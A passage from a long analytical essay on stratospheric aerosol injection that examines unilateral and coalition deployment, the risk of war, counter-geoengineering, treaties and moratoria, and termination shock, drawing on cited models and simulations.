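Martin and Moore, two American scholars writing in 2025, think unilateral use is a real danger because extreme heat could make SAI attractive to a desperate government. The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One* introduces their argument with Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, in which a heatwave kills 20 million people in India and the government starts injecting aerosols without asking anyone. American intelligence agencies called unilateral testing or use "a growing risk" in their 2021 assessment of climate change, according to *We Need an International Agreement on Climate Intervention*.

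A government in this position would weigh the costs differently than Horton expects. Sanctions might seem minor after millions of deaths, and other governments might hesitate to punish a grieving country.

But even in an emergency, a state would need years to build a fleet of aircraft. Twelve years after the decision to start, a programme on Smith and Wagner's schedule would be injecting only about 1 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, enough for less than 0.1°C of cooling. The government would have to stay determined throughout, while its rivals would have years to bargain with it or threaten it. The scenario becomes much more dangerous if the aircraft already exist, for example because the state has been running a small programme or can buy a complete system from a company.

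A government that began in an emergency might also cool too much. Its citizens would judge the programme by their own summers, and in simulations by Keys, Barnes and colleagues, large parts of the world could keep warming for a decade even while SAI held the global average temperature steady. A leader who had promised relief would then face pressure to raise the dose.

### Small coalitions

Horton's case for cooperation does not require every state to take part. In the SRM360 article, he notes that a small group of states could disregard the rest of the world much as a single state could.

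Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, explained why such a club might want to stay small. They agreed that a single small actor probably could not sustain a programme that harmed much of the world, because the powers it harmed would step in. Their model therefore lets a coalition deploy SRM only if its members together have enough power, measured for instance by population or economic output. Each region in the model wants to restore the temperature and rainfall of the early 2000s, but the best dose for doing so differs between regions. Once a coalition is strong enough, its members have a reason to refuse newcomers, because each one would pull the dose away from what they want. In emissions treaties, by contrast, members have a reason to welcome newcomers, because each one takes on some of the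 cost.

In the five-country example, the outcome depends heavily on how many countries a coalition needs. If any two countries could overcome the other three, D and E might compromise on 1.75°C, midway between their ideals. The total loss would be 3.06, only about a fifth less than with E alone. If it took three countries, neither side could form a coalition without C, which could hold out for its ideal of 1°C. The total loss would then fall to 1.5. In reality, two countries might be enough, because nobody could stop a programme that both the United States and China supported.

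These simple models leave out the cost of cooling, and the one by Ricke and colleagues restarts the bargaining each decade. When Heyen and Lehtomaa (2021) modelled three countries that could plan ahead, the two that wanted the least cooling sometimes accepted temporary losses to eventually form a majority against the free driver. Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues have since tested more than 1,800 possible coalitions in *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, using a model that links the economy to the climate.

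The members of a coalition need not be superpowers. *The middle powers roar* (Dove, Horton and Ricke, 2021) describes a scenario in which a small group of middle powers deploys SRM. Legal Planet's *What if someone just does it* (2021) describes an exercise in which teams of advisers had to respond to unauthorised deployments, one by a coalition of rich middle powers and another by a group of countries highly vulnerable to climate change. Scenarios like these cannot show how likely such a coalition is. But other states would find it awkward to punish a group of vulnerable countries, and a group of rich ones could split the cost and draw on an aircraft industry that a middle power acting alone would lack.

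### The limits of overcooling

A free driver would stop when it had the climate it wanted, and no government is likely to want an ice age. A more plausible extreme is a hot country that wants to restore pre-industrial temperatures after 3°C of warming. At 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year for each degree, this would take 36 million tonnes a year, more than 1,000 aircraft and about $50 billion a year. The real figures would be higher because larger injections cool less per tonne. Even the rapid programme that Horton and colleagues imagined would achieve only 1°C of cooling by mid-century, so severe overcooling would take decades and be visible to everyone as it developed.

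If the relationship from the GeoMIP simulations holds, cancelling all 3°C of warming would leave global rainfall about 2.7 per cent below its pre-industrial level. That would harm some regions badly but would not come close to starving 800 million people. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp add that free-driving could make deployment too fast, leaving little time to check for harm.

The extra cooling would also increase the masked warming. If the best level of cooling for the world were 1°C and a free driver chose 3°C, an interruption would expose people to three times as much sudden warming.

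## Could a dispute over deployment lead to war, and could agreements prevent it?

Other states might try to stop a free driver by force. The resulting conflict would almost certainly have to be nuclear to count as a global catastrophe, since even the Second World War fell well short of Tang and Kemp's threshold.

### From a drought to a war

Suppose a great power has been injecting sulfur dioxide for ten years when the monsoon fails in a rival country. The rival's government blames the injections and demands that they stop, but the operator refuses. The rival then tries to cancel the cooling or bombs the operator's airbases. The operator retaliates, and the fighting spreads until one side uses nuclear weapons.

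A severe drought would almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever SAI did to rainfall. In any decade, a country has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one one-in-50-year drought. Among ten countries with independent weather, the chance that at least one has such a drought in that decade is about 87 per cent.

Deployment would probably lead to blame, since governments already accuse one another of tampering with the weather. *How SRM Intersects with Geopolitics and Security* (Kabbej, 2026) describes repeated Iranian claims that Israel, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the United States steal Iran's clouds. *A Dose of Realism* (Sikorsky, 2025), an assessment for the Center for Climate and Security, an American research institute, gives two more cases. In 2024 India's defence minister raised the possibility that an enemy country was behind natural disasters near the Chinese border.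 After wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui in 2023, China ran a covert social media campaign blaming them on an American weather weapon.

None of these accusations led to fighting between states. But an accusation against an SAI operator would be harder to dismiss, because the operator really would be changing the climate. A moderate shift in rainfall can take decades to distinguish from chance, so neither side could settle the argument with data. Lavery (2025) argues in *Defence Strategic Communications* that this uncertainty makes climate cooling vulnerable to disinformation. A third country could spread false claims to worsen the quarrel.

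The government demanding a halt could recall its ambassador, seek arbitration or compensation, or impose sanctions, as states have done in other disputes. The closest parallel may be a shared river, where an upstream country can harm a downstream one in ways that are hard to distinguish from the effects of weather. In 2025 India suspended its obligations under its water treaty with Pakistan after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and Pakistan later accused India of using water as a weapon by opening dams during heavy rain. The two nuclear-armed countries had fought for four days that May, but over the attack rather than the water. Sikorsky notes that river agreements have often helped keep the peace, although violent incidents linked to water are becoming more common.

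There is much less evidence that a state would attack the airbases. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, so states do sometimes destroy facilities they fear. Neither raid started a wider war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, argue that only major powers or coalitions could deploy SRM, and that probably only another powerful state would attack one of them. Such an attack could start a war between great powers, so most governments would think it out of proportion to the harm from SRM. The Soviet Union never carried out its threat against the American copper needles.

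The last step, from a limited strike to nuclear war, is conjecture for SAI. Parker and his co-authors point out that leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes to decide, whereas a dispute over cooling could run for months or years before either side's actions clearly affected the climate. That would give diplomats time. The advantage would disappear once the two sides started fighting, because they would then face the ordinary dangers of a war between nuclear powers, including false alarms.

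A quarrel over SAI might add more to the risk of war by worsening an existing rivalry than by starting a war directly. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war between great powers is 0.5 per cent a year, or about 22 per cent over 50 years. If the quarrel raised the yearly chance by a tenth, to 0.55 per cent, the 50-year figure would be about 24 per cent. Nobody knows the actual yearly chance or how much a quarrel would raise it. SAI could also reduce tension if it prevented heatwaves and crop failures that would have set states against each other.

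### Would it make a useful weapon?

Sikorsky thinks Vladimir Putin is unlikely to attack Britain with solar geoengineering, a scenario that several British news stories imagined in 2025. Armed forces generally want precise and reliable tools, and SAI would be slow and uncertain and would also affect the country that used it. Many SRM researchers agree. In SRM360's *Should SRM Be Seen as a Security Issue?*, the governance researcher Burgess Langshaw Power writes that SRM "cannot be directly weaponized".

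An operator could aim SAI to a limited extent by choosing which hemisphere to cool, and so dry out the Sahel or north-eastern Brazil. But a state could not single out one enemy this way, because the same injection would change rainfall across dozens of countries.

Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, object that a weapon does not have to be precise. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons also harm people indiscriminately, and states have built all three. A state can also coerce others by threatening to use a powerful technology, or to withhold it. The risk of harming itself might not stop a state from making such threats, since nuclear powers routinely make threats that would be disastrous for them to carry out.

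*Scientific models versus power politics* (Corry, McLaren and Kornbech, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 security specialists from the United States, Denmark, Canada, Britain, Russia and NATO, and on notes from eight workshops. One British interviewee said that "if you can control weather patterns over another country you can blackmail them". A Canadian thought an aggressor might accept damage to itself if it could cope better than its target. Others wondered whether deployment could trigger NATO's mutual defence clause, and expected a rival to consider how to destroy the technology. Interviewees often brought up counter-geoengineering without being asked.

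The sample is small and includes nobody from China or the developing world, because the researchers found the interviewees through contacts in Arctic security. Many interviewees knew little about SRM beyond a short description they had just read. The blackmail mentioned would require control over another country's weather, which SAI would not provide. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what SAI could do, but better evidence of how defence ministries might react to it. A government could start an arms race because it believed its rival had a working weapon, even if that belief was wrong.

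A threat to deploy would be a slow form of coercion, since a new programme would take more than a decade to produce even slight cooling, whereas a tariff takes effect much sooner. A threat to stop an established programme that was masking a lot of warming would be more frightening, although the operator would suffer from the heat too.

A contributor to SRM360 sees more use for SAI in "grey-zone" conflict (hostile acts short of war), because slowly changing a rival's climate could weaken it over time. Talk of hostile uses can itself raise tensions. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, criticizes two reports for offering thin evidence that China will use atmospheric modification to damage American farming and power generation. It cautions that such rhetoric could make international conditions for research more hostile. The political scientist Robert Jervis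 described how this can happen in his "spiral model", in which each side takes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with precautions of its own.

### What the main powers want

Governments have said little about their aims. The six articles in *Planetary Power*, the Carnegie study that Lazard edited, use public information to infer the positions of several states and global industries. Its introduction describes their interests, goals and strategies as only partly formed but evolving quickly. This means that positions have not yet hardened, but the uncertainty could be dangerous in a crisis, because a government would have to guess how much its rivals cared.

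A role-playing exercise in September 2025 gives some idea of how governments might respond to a deployment proposal. More than 25 foreign policy and security experts responded to an invented plan from Canada and Britain (Sikorsky, Greensfelder and Lyons, 2026, *Climate Intervention at High Latitudes*). The two countries would inject 3 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year at 60 degrees north from 2035 to protect Arctic ice, with the total rising to 14 million tonnes worldwide by 2100.

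The report concludes from the exercise, interviews and other research that Russia would be the main security risk. Russia might see advantages in a warmer Arctic, and might respond with disinformation, extra troops in the region or sabotage. China might criticise the plan mildly in public and welcome it in private, because it would expect to benefit without taking responsibility. The African Union would ask what the plan would do to African rainfall and why developing countries had so little part in the science.

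Nobody played the United States, which is a serious gap, and experts acting as governments may behave more dramatically than real officials would. Still, the participants' first reactions followed existing rivalries much more than the climate projections they were given. Free-driver economic models instead assume that each state works out its ideal temperature and acts on it.

### Cancelling another country's cooling

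A state that opposed a deployment might be able to use counter-geoengineering, an option between sanctions and bombing in severity. Parker and his co-authors divide it into two kinds. A "countervailing" method adds something that warms the planet, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas or particles designed to let sunlight in and trap heat. A "neutralising" method acts on the aerosol itself, for example with a base that reacts with the sulfuric acid or a material that makes the droplets clump together and fall out sooner.

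Neither kind of countermeasure exists, and both would be difficult. One candidate for offsetting the cooling is difluoromethane, a refrigerant gas that lasts about five years in the air. By a rough calculation, offsetting a forcing of −1 watt per square metre would take around 15 million tonnes a year, roughly ten times the world's output of all refrigerants of its type. An amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries to cut their use of these gases. And if the gas affected rainfall as carbon dioxide does, a state that used it to undo a drought could restore the old temperature and still have less rain than before.

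A state's threat to counteract SRM would be credible only if the method cost much less than the harm the state expected from SRM, had tolerable side effects, and wore off about as fast as the aerosol. Sulfur hexafluoride fails the last condition because the gas stays in the air for more than 3,000 years, which is why Parker and his co-authors compare it to a doomsday device.

A credible threat to cancel the cooling could prevent deployment. In a simple game, state A would gain from SRM, and state B would lose. If A deploys, B would rather cancel the cooling than live with it, and A would rather have no SRM than pay for cooling that B cancels. A can foresee B's response, so it never deploys. B in effect has a veto, and A must negotiate.

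The result depends on A moving first and knowing what B wants. In reality, each would have to guess how determined the other was, and might keep adding cooling or warming in the hope that the other would give up. B could also use its veto to extract concessions, even if nearly every other country supported the programme.

Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, reached a darker result by letting both countries act at once. Written in terms of cooling, each country in their model chooses an amount *g*, and a negative *g* means warming. The planet cools by *Y*, the sum of the two. A country whose ideal amount of cooling is *x* suffers a loss of:

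(*b*/2)(*x* − *Y*)² + (*c*/2)*g*²

Here *b* measures how much the country minds the wrong temperature, and *c* how much it costs to change the temperature. Each country's best choice is *g* = (*b*/*c*)(*x* − *Y*), so the cheaper the technology, the more it tries to change the temperature.

Suppose A wants 2°C of cooling, B wants none, *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.5.

| Outcome | Net cooling | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
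|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cooling is possible | 1.6°C | 0.80 | 2.56 | 3.36 |
| Both act, with no treaty | 0.9°C | 6.17 | 3.95 | 10.12 |
| Both agree not to intervene | 0°C | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Both agree on a joint programme | 0.9°C | 1.18 | 0.94 | 2.12 |

Without counter-geoengineering, country A cools the planet alone and has no reason to sign a treaty. If country B can respond and there is no treaty, A injects enough for 4.4°C of cooling and B adds enough for 3.6°C of warming. Both are then worse off than under a treaty for either a joint programme or no intervention. The prospect of this clash may push them to agree, but A prefers the joint programme and B prefers no intervention, and the clash goes ahead if they cannot settle on one.

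A treaty can also fail when the two countries nearly agree. If A wanted 1.2°C of cooling and B wanted 0.8°C, B would lose 0.04 in the clash and 0.08 in the joint programme, mostly because it would have to share the programme's cost. The clash would be mild, with B cancelling only about 0.4°C of cooling.

Real states would run out of money or materials before reaching the larger figures. But even a smaller contest could be dangerous, because the atmosphere would hold large amounts of both a cooling agent and a warming agent. If one side's supply failed, almost nothing would offset the effect of the other side's agent.

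The student groups in Bologna also earned far less once teams could cancel one another's production. That experiment and these models suggest that counter-geoengineering would discourage a lone deployment only if states could also negotiate. Developing it without a forum for talks would probably make a conflict worse.

### What existing treaties cover

The most relevant treaty is the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). The American military had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to make rain fall on enemy supply routes, and in 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on such methods. Möller and Young write that the original proposal would in effect have banned SRM, but that the United States insisted on weaker wording.

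ENMOD prohibits military or other hostile use of environmental modification if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe and the user means them to damage another member state. An operator that caused a drought while trying to cool the planet would not be in breach, because the treaty allows peaceful uses. The treaty also does not ban threats, so it does not cover the coercion that worries Möller and Young. About 80 states have joined, but not France, which is one of the four countries that can build both airframes and engines without a partner. A member with a complaint can take it to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

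In 2010, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on geoengineering that many writers, including Horton, call a moratorium. Its wording is much weaker than that, according to Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment Should Get a Chilly Reception* (2025), by Sue Biniaz and Daniel Bodansky, two specialists in international climate law. The decision invites governments to "consider" guidance against climate-related geoengineering until there are effective controls, and it exempts some small-scale research. It is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

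The United Nations Environment Assembly has considered two proposals on geoengineering and adopted neither. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries asked for an assessment, but the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts on SRM, then withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree. Some feared that an expert group would make SRM look legitimate, and African countries wanted a commitment not to use it. Africa's environment ministers called for this commitment again in July 2025. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* reports that in May 2026 the UN's environment programme published a working paper in which SRM was not considered "a viable climate response".

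Existing law would therefore do little to stop a determined operator, and it would give an injured state few ways to seek redress short of sanctions or force.

### A moratorium on deployment

The most common proposal is an international moratorium on deployment that allows research to continue. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and officials, recommended one in 2023, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Response to Overshoot Commission Report*. Gilman also argues for one in *Hazy Ideas*. A moratorium would give states a clear rule to uphold, and outsiders could check compliance because they could probably detect a sulfur programme before it affected their climate.

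Biniaz and Bodansky also consider deployment premature, but they think a negotiated moratorium is the wrong response. They expect governments to disagree over its scope, its legal force and how it would end, because some want to prevent SRM permanently and others want political cover for research. The negotiations would take time and attention. The states most likely to deploy irresponsibly could refuse to sign the ban or could break it, so it might restrain only states already inclined to act responsibly.

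Biniaz and Bodansky also fear that a pause would become permanent. The 1982 whaling moratorium was meant to last until scientists had assessed the stocks, but it has become a lasting ban in practice. The word "moratorium" could also make SRM research look disreputable and push some of it out of public view. Instead of a treaty, they want governments, funders and companies to declare that deployment is premature, and to back this with open research and regular scientific assessments.

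The history of nuclear testing supports part of their argument. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain informally agreed to stop testing in late 1958. France, which had not agreed to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. But in 1963 the superpowers signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests, so the failed pause did not prevent a more durable agreement.

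Biniaz and Bodansky accept that a norm would not stop an irresponsible state, but they say a moratorium would not either. A norm is quicker to set up but easier to abandon. For preventing war, the main advantage of a formal ban is that other states could object by showing that someone was injecting aerosols, without having to prove that SAI had caused a drought. But a government might feel obliged to punish a breach, which could start the escalation the ban was supposed to prevent.

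### Talks between the United States and China

Horton and colleagues found that only the United States and China could deploy SAI at scale over the objections of others. If that is right, an understanding between those two would do more to prevent a war than a global treaty that left one of them out. It could be as modest as a promise to give notice of outdoor tests and to consult before any deployment. Security specialists interviewed by Corry and his co-authors suggested similar models from nuclear arms control, although one thought Russia might prefer to deal with the United States alone.

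The two governments are in a poor position to start negotiating. Kabbej notes that they use energy to pressure each other, and that the United States has withdrawn from important international climate bodies. The Antarctic and test-ban treaties show that hostile superpowers can agree when both want the same thing. However, other countries would have reason to distrust a private bargain over their weather, and such a bargain might increase the chance of a joint deployment that nobody could stop.

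Agreements also need a way to check what each side is doing, and *From Particles to Policy*, the 2026 paper on engineered particles, suggests two. States could agree on a range for the radiative forcing that SAI causes, and each could estimate the forcing from its own measurements of the particle layer. Manufacturers could also put trace elements or isotopes into the particles, so that states could trace a sample from the stratosphere to its maker. All the data would go into a public database. Trials would begin with tiny releases, then involve two or three states, and later include exercises in which one participant deliberately broke the rules to see whether the others noticed.

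Three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust, and the fourth, Matthew Waxman, is a law professor at Columbia University. The scheme depends on solid particles like those Stardust is developing and would not work fully with sulfate, so the company would gain if governments adopted it. The paper says that deployment is premature, and it does not propose a system for governing SAI.

The paper's historical examples are useful whatever its authors' interests. American and Soviet leaders accepted limits on their missiles because each side could count the other's. But the paper also describes how measurement can fall short. More than 300 monitoring stations support the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, and they detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty has still not entered into force because several important states have not ratified it.

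The scheme would show whether an operator had kept its promise, which is much easier to establish than whether SAI caused a particular drought. This could remove one source of suspicion between governments that had agreed on a programme. It would do less to reassure a country that had never consented, since its farmers could lose a harvest even if every operator stayed within the agreed range. If a state secretly injected ordinary sulfur dioxide, the missing tags would show that the material was unauthorised, but investigators would have to find the aircraft to learn which state had injected it.

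## What would happen if deployment stopped suddenly?

A war, a financial collapse or a hostile new government could ground the aircraft that maintain a sulfate layer. The layer would disappear within a few years, but much of the carbon dioxide whose warming it had masked would stay in the air for centuries. The planet would then warm towards the temperature it would have reached without SAI. A large, fast rebound of this kind is called termination shock.

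### How fast the warming would return

Two delays would slow the temperature rebound. The aerosol would fall out gradually, with 92 per cent remaining a month after the last flight and more than half remaining after eight months, according to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018). The oceans would then take years to warm.

A simple energy-balance model combines the two delays. It treats the air, land and upper ocean as one store of heat, which warms faster the further its temperature is below the level that the current forcing would eventually produce. If SAI was masking *M* degrees of warming, the amount that has returned *t* years after the last flight is:

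*W* = *M* × [1 − (τe^(−*t*/τ) − *a*e^(−*t*/*a*)) / (τ − *a*)]

Here *a* is the lifetime of the aerosol, about one year, and τ measures how slowly the surface responds. Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, found an average τ of 6.3 years when they stopped SRM abruptly in 11 climate models. With these values, 6 per cent of the masked warming has returned after one year, 16 per cent after two, 46 per cent after five and 76 per cent after ten.

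The planet is now warming by 0.27°C per decade because of human activity, according to Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. If that warming continued alongside the rebound, the first decade after a stop would look like this:

| Masked warming | Rebound in ten years | Total, with other warming at today's rate | Compared with today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | 0.2°C | 0.5°C | about 2 times |
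| 1°C | 0.8°C | 1.0°C | about 4 times |
| 3°C | 2.3°C | 2.5°C | about 9 times |

Warming would be fastest in the second and third years after deployment stopped. If deployment had been masking 3°C of warming, the planet would warm by about a third of a degree in the third year, more than it now warms in a decade.

The 11 models differ, and a typical spread in τ would put the share that returns within a decade between 66 and 87 per cent. Parker and Irvine use one half, which would make the rebounds 0.15, 0.5 and 1.5°C. Their share is lower because they count all the warming that would eventually arrive, including the part the deep ocean would delay for centuries, while the table counts only the warming SAI was holding back when it stopped.

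### What a sudden stop does in simulations

Jones and colleagues used a GeoMIP experiment called G2, in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year from its pre-industrial level and a slowly dimming sun cancels the warming. After 50 years, the world had warmed by 0.12°C with the dimming and by 1.33°C without it, so SRM was masking about 1.2°C. The modellers then restored the sun to full strength and ran the models for another 20 years.

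In the decade after the stop, the models warmed on average 4.1 times as fast (range 2.4 to 7) as they did when carbon dioxide rose without SRM. This is roughly 1.2°C in ten years, about what the simple model predicts for an instant loss of forcing. Global rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast, and Arctic sea ice shrank 4.3 times as fast in the five models with usable data. Land and high latitudes warmed soonest.

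In seven of the ten models that simulated plant growth, the steady increase in growth from extra carbon dioxide slowed after deployment stopped. In the other three it sped up, because warming soils released nitrogen that fertilised the plants. Jones and colleagues warn that the speed-up may not be robust, since it was statistically significant in only one of those three models. They present the experiment as a comparison of models, not a forecast. In *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, McCusker, Armour and colleagues (2014) simulated aerosol injection instead of a dimmer sun, with emissions continuing throughout. When the injections ended, land warmed abruptly and far outside the twentieth-century range.

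The ecological evidence comes from a milder GeoMIP experiment, G4. Four models simulated injecting 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year at the equator from 2020 to 2070, under moderate emissions, and then stopping. If masking 1°C of warming takes 8 to 16 million tonnes a year, that dose would mask roughly 0.3 to 0.6°C.

Ecologists convert such results into "climate velocity", the speed at which a species would have to move to stay at its usual temperature. If a place warms by 0.1°C a year, and the temperature falls by 0.01°C with each kilometre towards the pole, the velocity is 10 kilometres a year. In the decade after the stop, the median velocity in G4 was 10.4 kilometres a year on land and 12.8 in the oceans. That is more than four times the recent velocity on land and more than six times at sea. It is also nearly three times what the same emissions would cause without SAI.

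Animals have been shifting their ranges by about 1.7 kilometres a year in response to recent warming. In the regions with the most mammal species, temperature zones would move after the stop faster than the median speed at which 93 per cent of mammals spread. Amphibians spread more slowly and live mostly in the parts of the land where these zones would move fastest. Over 29 per cent of the land, the zones of suitable temperature and suitable rainfall would also move in sharply different directions, at more than double the speed expected without SAI.

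These numbers measure exposure to danger, not extinctions. The scenario starts as well as stops abruptly because it was designed to find an upper bound. Ten-year trends are also sensitive to events such as El Niño. But the dose was small, so even a programme that masked only half a degree could seriously harm wild species if it ended overnight, although farmers could cope by changing their crops.

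### Why an interruption might be short

Simulations like these assume that SRM stops for good and don't estimate how likely that is. Parker and Irvine argue that commentators have judged the risk by its worst outcome alone. By their definition, termination shock can happen only if SRM is masking a lot of warming, stops abruptly, and stays off for many months or longer. They think it would be fairly easy to prevent at least one of these conditions.

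They suggest that a rebound of up to 0.2°C per decade would be tolerable, since warming would peak at that rate even with strong emission cuts. If half the masked warming returns within a decade, a programme could mask up to 0.4°C and stay within this limit. With the faster rebound in the table, it could mask only about 0.26°C. Operators could therefore try SAI at a low dose and stop suddenly without exceeding the limit. A larger programme could also end safely if the operator phased it out at 0.2°C per decade, which would take 50 years for each degree masked.

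An unplanned stop would leave some time to recover. Parker and Irvine's figures for how fast land and sea respond imply that about 5 per cent of the eventual warming would return within six months and 12 per cent within a year. The one-store model gives slower warming because it ignores how quickly land heats up. Grounding the aircraft for six months would therefore add about 0.05°C if SAI had been masking 1°C. SRM360's *What is termination shock* puts the deadline for restarting at a year or two. Marine cloud brightening would allow only weeks, because its particles last days.

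Interruptions are very likely in a programme that runs for decades. *From Particles to Policy* calls operational failures inevitable and lists grounded aircraft, broken supply chains, volcanic eruptions and political crises among the causes. The danger therefore depends mostly on how quickly flights could resume.

Parker and Irvine think that someone could usually resume deployment. A programme of any size would use hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so terrorists would struggle to destroy enough of them, although a cyberattack might disable the whole system at once. Spare aircraft anywhere in the world could take over. Governments already pay for similar backups, such as reserve power stations. The European Union, China and Russia each built satellite navigation systems although they could use the American one.

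Countries would rarely lack the money for deployment. Parker and Irvine assume that a large programme would need $50 billion of equipment and then $12.5 billion a year. They calculate that the combined output of the world's 20 largest economies would have to fall by more than 90 per cent, from nearly $62 trillion to $5 trillion, before a first-year bill of $50 billion exceeded 1 per cent of it. Even after losing 70 per cent of its economy, the United States or China could pay alone with less than 1 per cent of its output. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21 per cent, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza together cut it by 13 per cent.

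A government might also stop SAI on purpose, but Parker and Irvine argue that most opponents would want a gradual end, just as opponents of a nuclear power station want it closed safely. An opponent who wanted an abrupt end would have to impose it on every country able to fly the missions. If several countries could fly them, none could end SAI alone. Parker and Irvine admit that this is also a drawback, because a poor country that SAI was harming could not end it either.

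They accept that a nuclear-armed state might demand a halt after a drought. But they doubt that SAI could do more harm than termination shock without anyone noticing while the dose was still small. This is persuasive for global harm but less so for harm to a single country, where a damaging shift in rainfall could take decades to prove and the government might act on suspicion alone.

### Could anyone restart it?

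A state that could afford to replace a lost fleet might still be unable to do so within a year or two. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 360 purpose-built aircraft, and Smith and Wagner allowed seven years to develop the first of them. Even with a finished design, a factory would need years to build hundreds. A quick restart would therefore require existing aircraft, trained crews, airfields and sulfur stocks outside the disaster area.

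Whether governments would pay for that is uncertain. Tang and Kemp point out in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* that complex systems rarely have strong backups, because economic incentives favour cutting costs. They cite an estimate that 3 billion more doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost $18 billion to $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits. Governments still did not produce enough. Parker and Irvine themselves mention the New Orleans levees and the Fukushima nuclear plant, where people failed to guard against foreseeable dangers.

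The vaccine example shows that governments can pass up an excellent bargain, but it involved sharing doses among countries. One country could restart SAI for everybody, and a great power facing rapid warming at home would have a selfish reason to do so. For a disaster confined to one region, Parker and Irvine have the stronger argument, if the spare aircraft exist.

They acknowledge that their case is much weaker for a global disaster. A nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could remove every country's ability to fly, and backup aircraft would not help if nobody could operate them. The disaster that stopped SAI would then also prevent its return. Smooth scenarios cannot capture such events. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) argue that SRM acts on the climate so quickly that researchers cannot assess termination shock with pathways that average out sudden political and economic shocks.

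### The double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario in which the world uses SAI to hold temperatures steady while emissions stay high. The masked warming grows, as it would if SAI led governments to delay emission cuts. People keep the programme going because they fear an interruption. Then a catastrophe with some other cause destroys their ability to continue, and the survivors face rapid warming.

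How large a first disaster it would take to stop SAI depends on who runs the programme. If one state runs it alone, a local war or financial collapse might be enough. But the rest of the world would still function, and other states could take over the injections, if only to phase them out gradually. Baum and colleagues expect such a programme to be short-lived and therefore to mask little warming. A programme with broad international support would be harder to interrupt, and could last long enough to mask a great deal of warming. They judge that neither world war would have stopped one, since countries such as the United States kept their industrial capacity. Broad support would therefore make a sudden stop less likely but more damaging if it happened.

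Their main example is a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity and ends trade between regions. The survivors live in isolated farming areas. As their fertiliser and fuel run out, they return to manual labour and harvests shrink. Without SAI, they would probably cope, since people have lived this way for most of history.

If the climate warmed by several degrees in a decade, a few days of extreme heat while crops were flowering could ruin a harvest. Survivors could store food from good years or trade with neighbours whose harvests had not failed, but the speed of the warming would be harder to handle. Farmers would not know which crops to plant, because last year's weather would be a poor guide and no scientists would be left to forecast next year's. Even if they knew, they might not have the right seed. In the worst case, none of their crops could survive a whole growing season.

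In an account they describe as exploratory, Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, though they also thought survivors might adapt and rebuild. By the calculation above, temperatures would rise several degrees in a decade only if SAI had been masking at least 3°C. With 1°C masked, survivors would face about 0.8°C of extra warming over the decade, which would hurt them but probably not change which crops they could grow in most places. If industry collapsed, its emissions would stop, but the sulfate pollution that now cools the lower atmosphere would wash out within weeks, adding some warming with or without SAI.

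The paper also considers two reasons its assumption that survivors would be worse off in a world that had used SAI could be wrong, though it still treats the assumption as reasonable. Decades of milder climate might have left societies richer and better able to withstand a disaster. Slow effects of heat, such as the collapse of ice sheets, might also not begin if survivors could resume SAI.

They conclude that SAI would reduce the overall risk of permanent collapse only if it cut the risk from ordinary warming by more than the risk it added. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a global disaster stops SAI at some point, and that the rebound then adds 5 percentage points to the chance that civilisation never recovers. SAI would add half a percentage point to the risk of permanent collapse, so it would have to cut the risk from ordinary warming by more than that. Both inputs are invented,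 and nobody has good estimates of either.

### Nuclear war

A nuclear war could stop SAI by wrecking aircraft and airfields, by damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions, or by leaving governments with more urgent tasks.

Tang and Kemp write that SAI would worsen any nuclear winter, the cooling caused by soot from burning cities. That depends on whether people compare the drop in temperature or the temperature reached. Suppose a war ended SAI that was masking 1°C of warming, and soot cooled the planet by 2°C two years after the war. By then about 0.16°C of the masked warming would have returned, so the planet would be 1.84°C colder than before the war. Without SAI, it would have cooled by the full 2°C, but from a starting point 1°C warmer. The drop would therefore be slightly smaller with SAI, but the planet would be about 0.8°C colder. The lower temperature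 would matter most where crops already grow close to their cold limit.

The recovery is the more dangerous part. When the soot cleared, the planet would regain the 2°C it had lost and warm by the further 1°C that SAI had been masking. Survivors who had switched to hardy crops would have to switch back, then switch again to crops suited to a climate none of them had farmed in. If soot stayed in the air for several years, it would delay this warming and make some of it more gradual, which might help if anyone used the time to restart SAI. Distrust after the war would make it difficult to restart SAI jointly, but a neutral country with its own aircraft would not need the consent of the countries that had fought.

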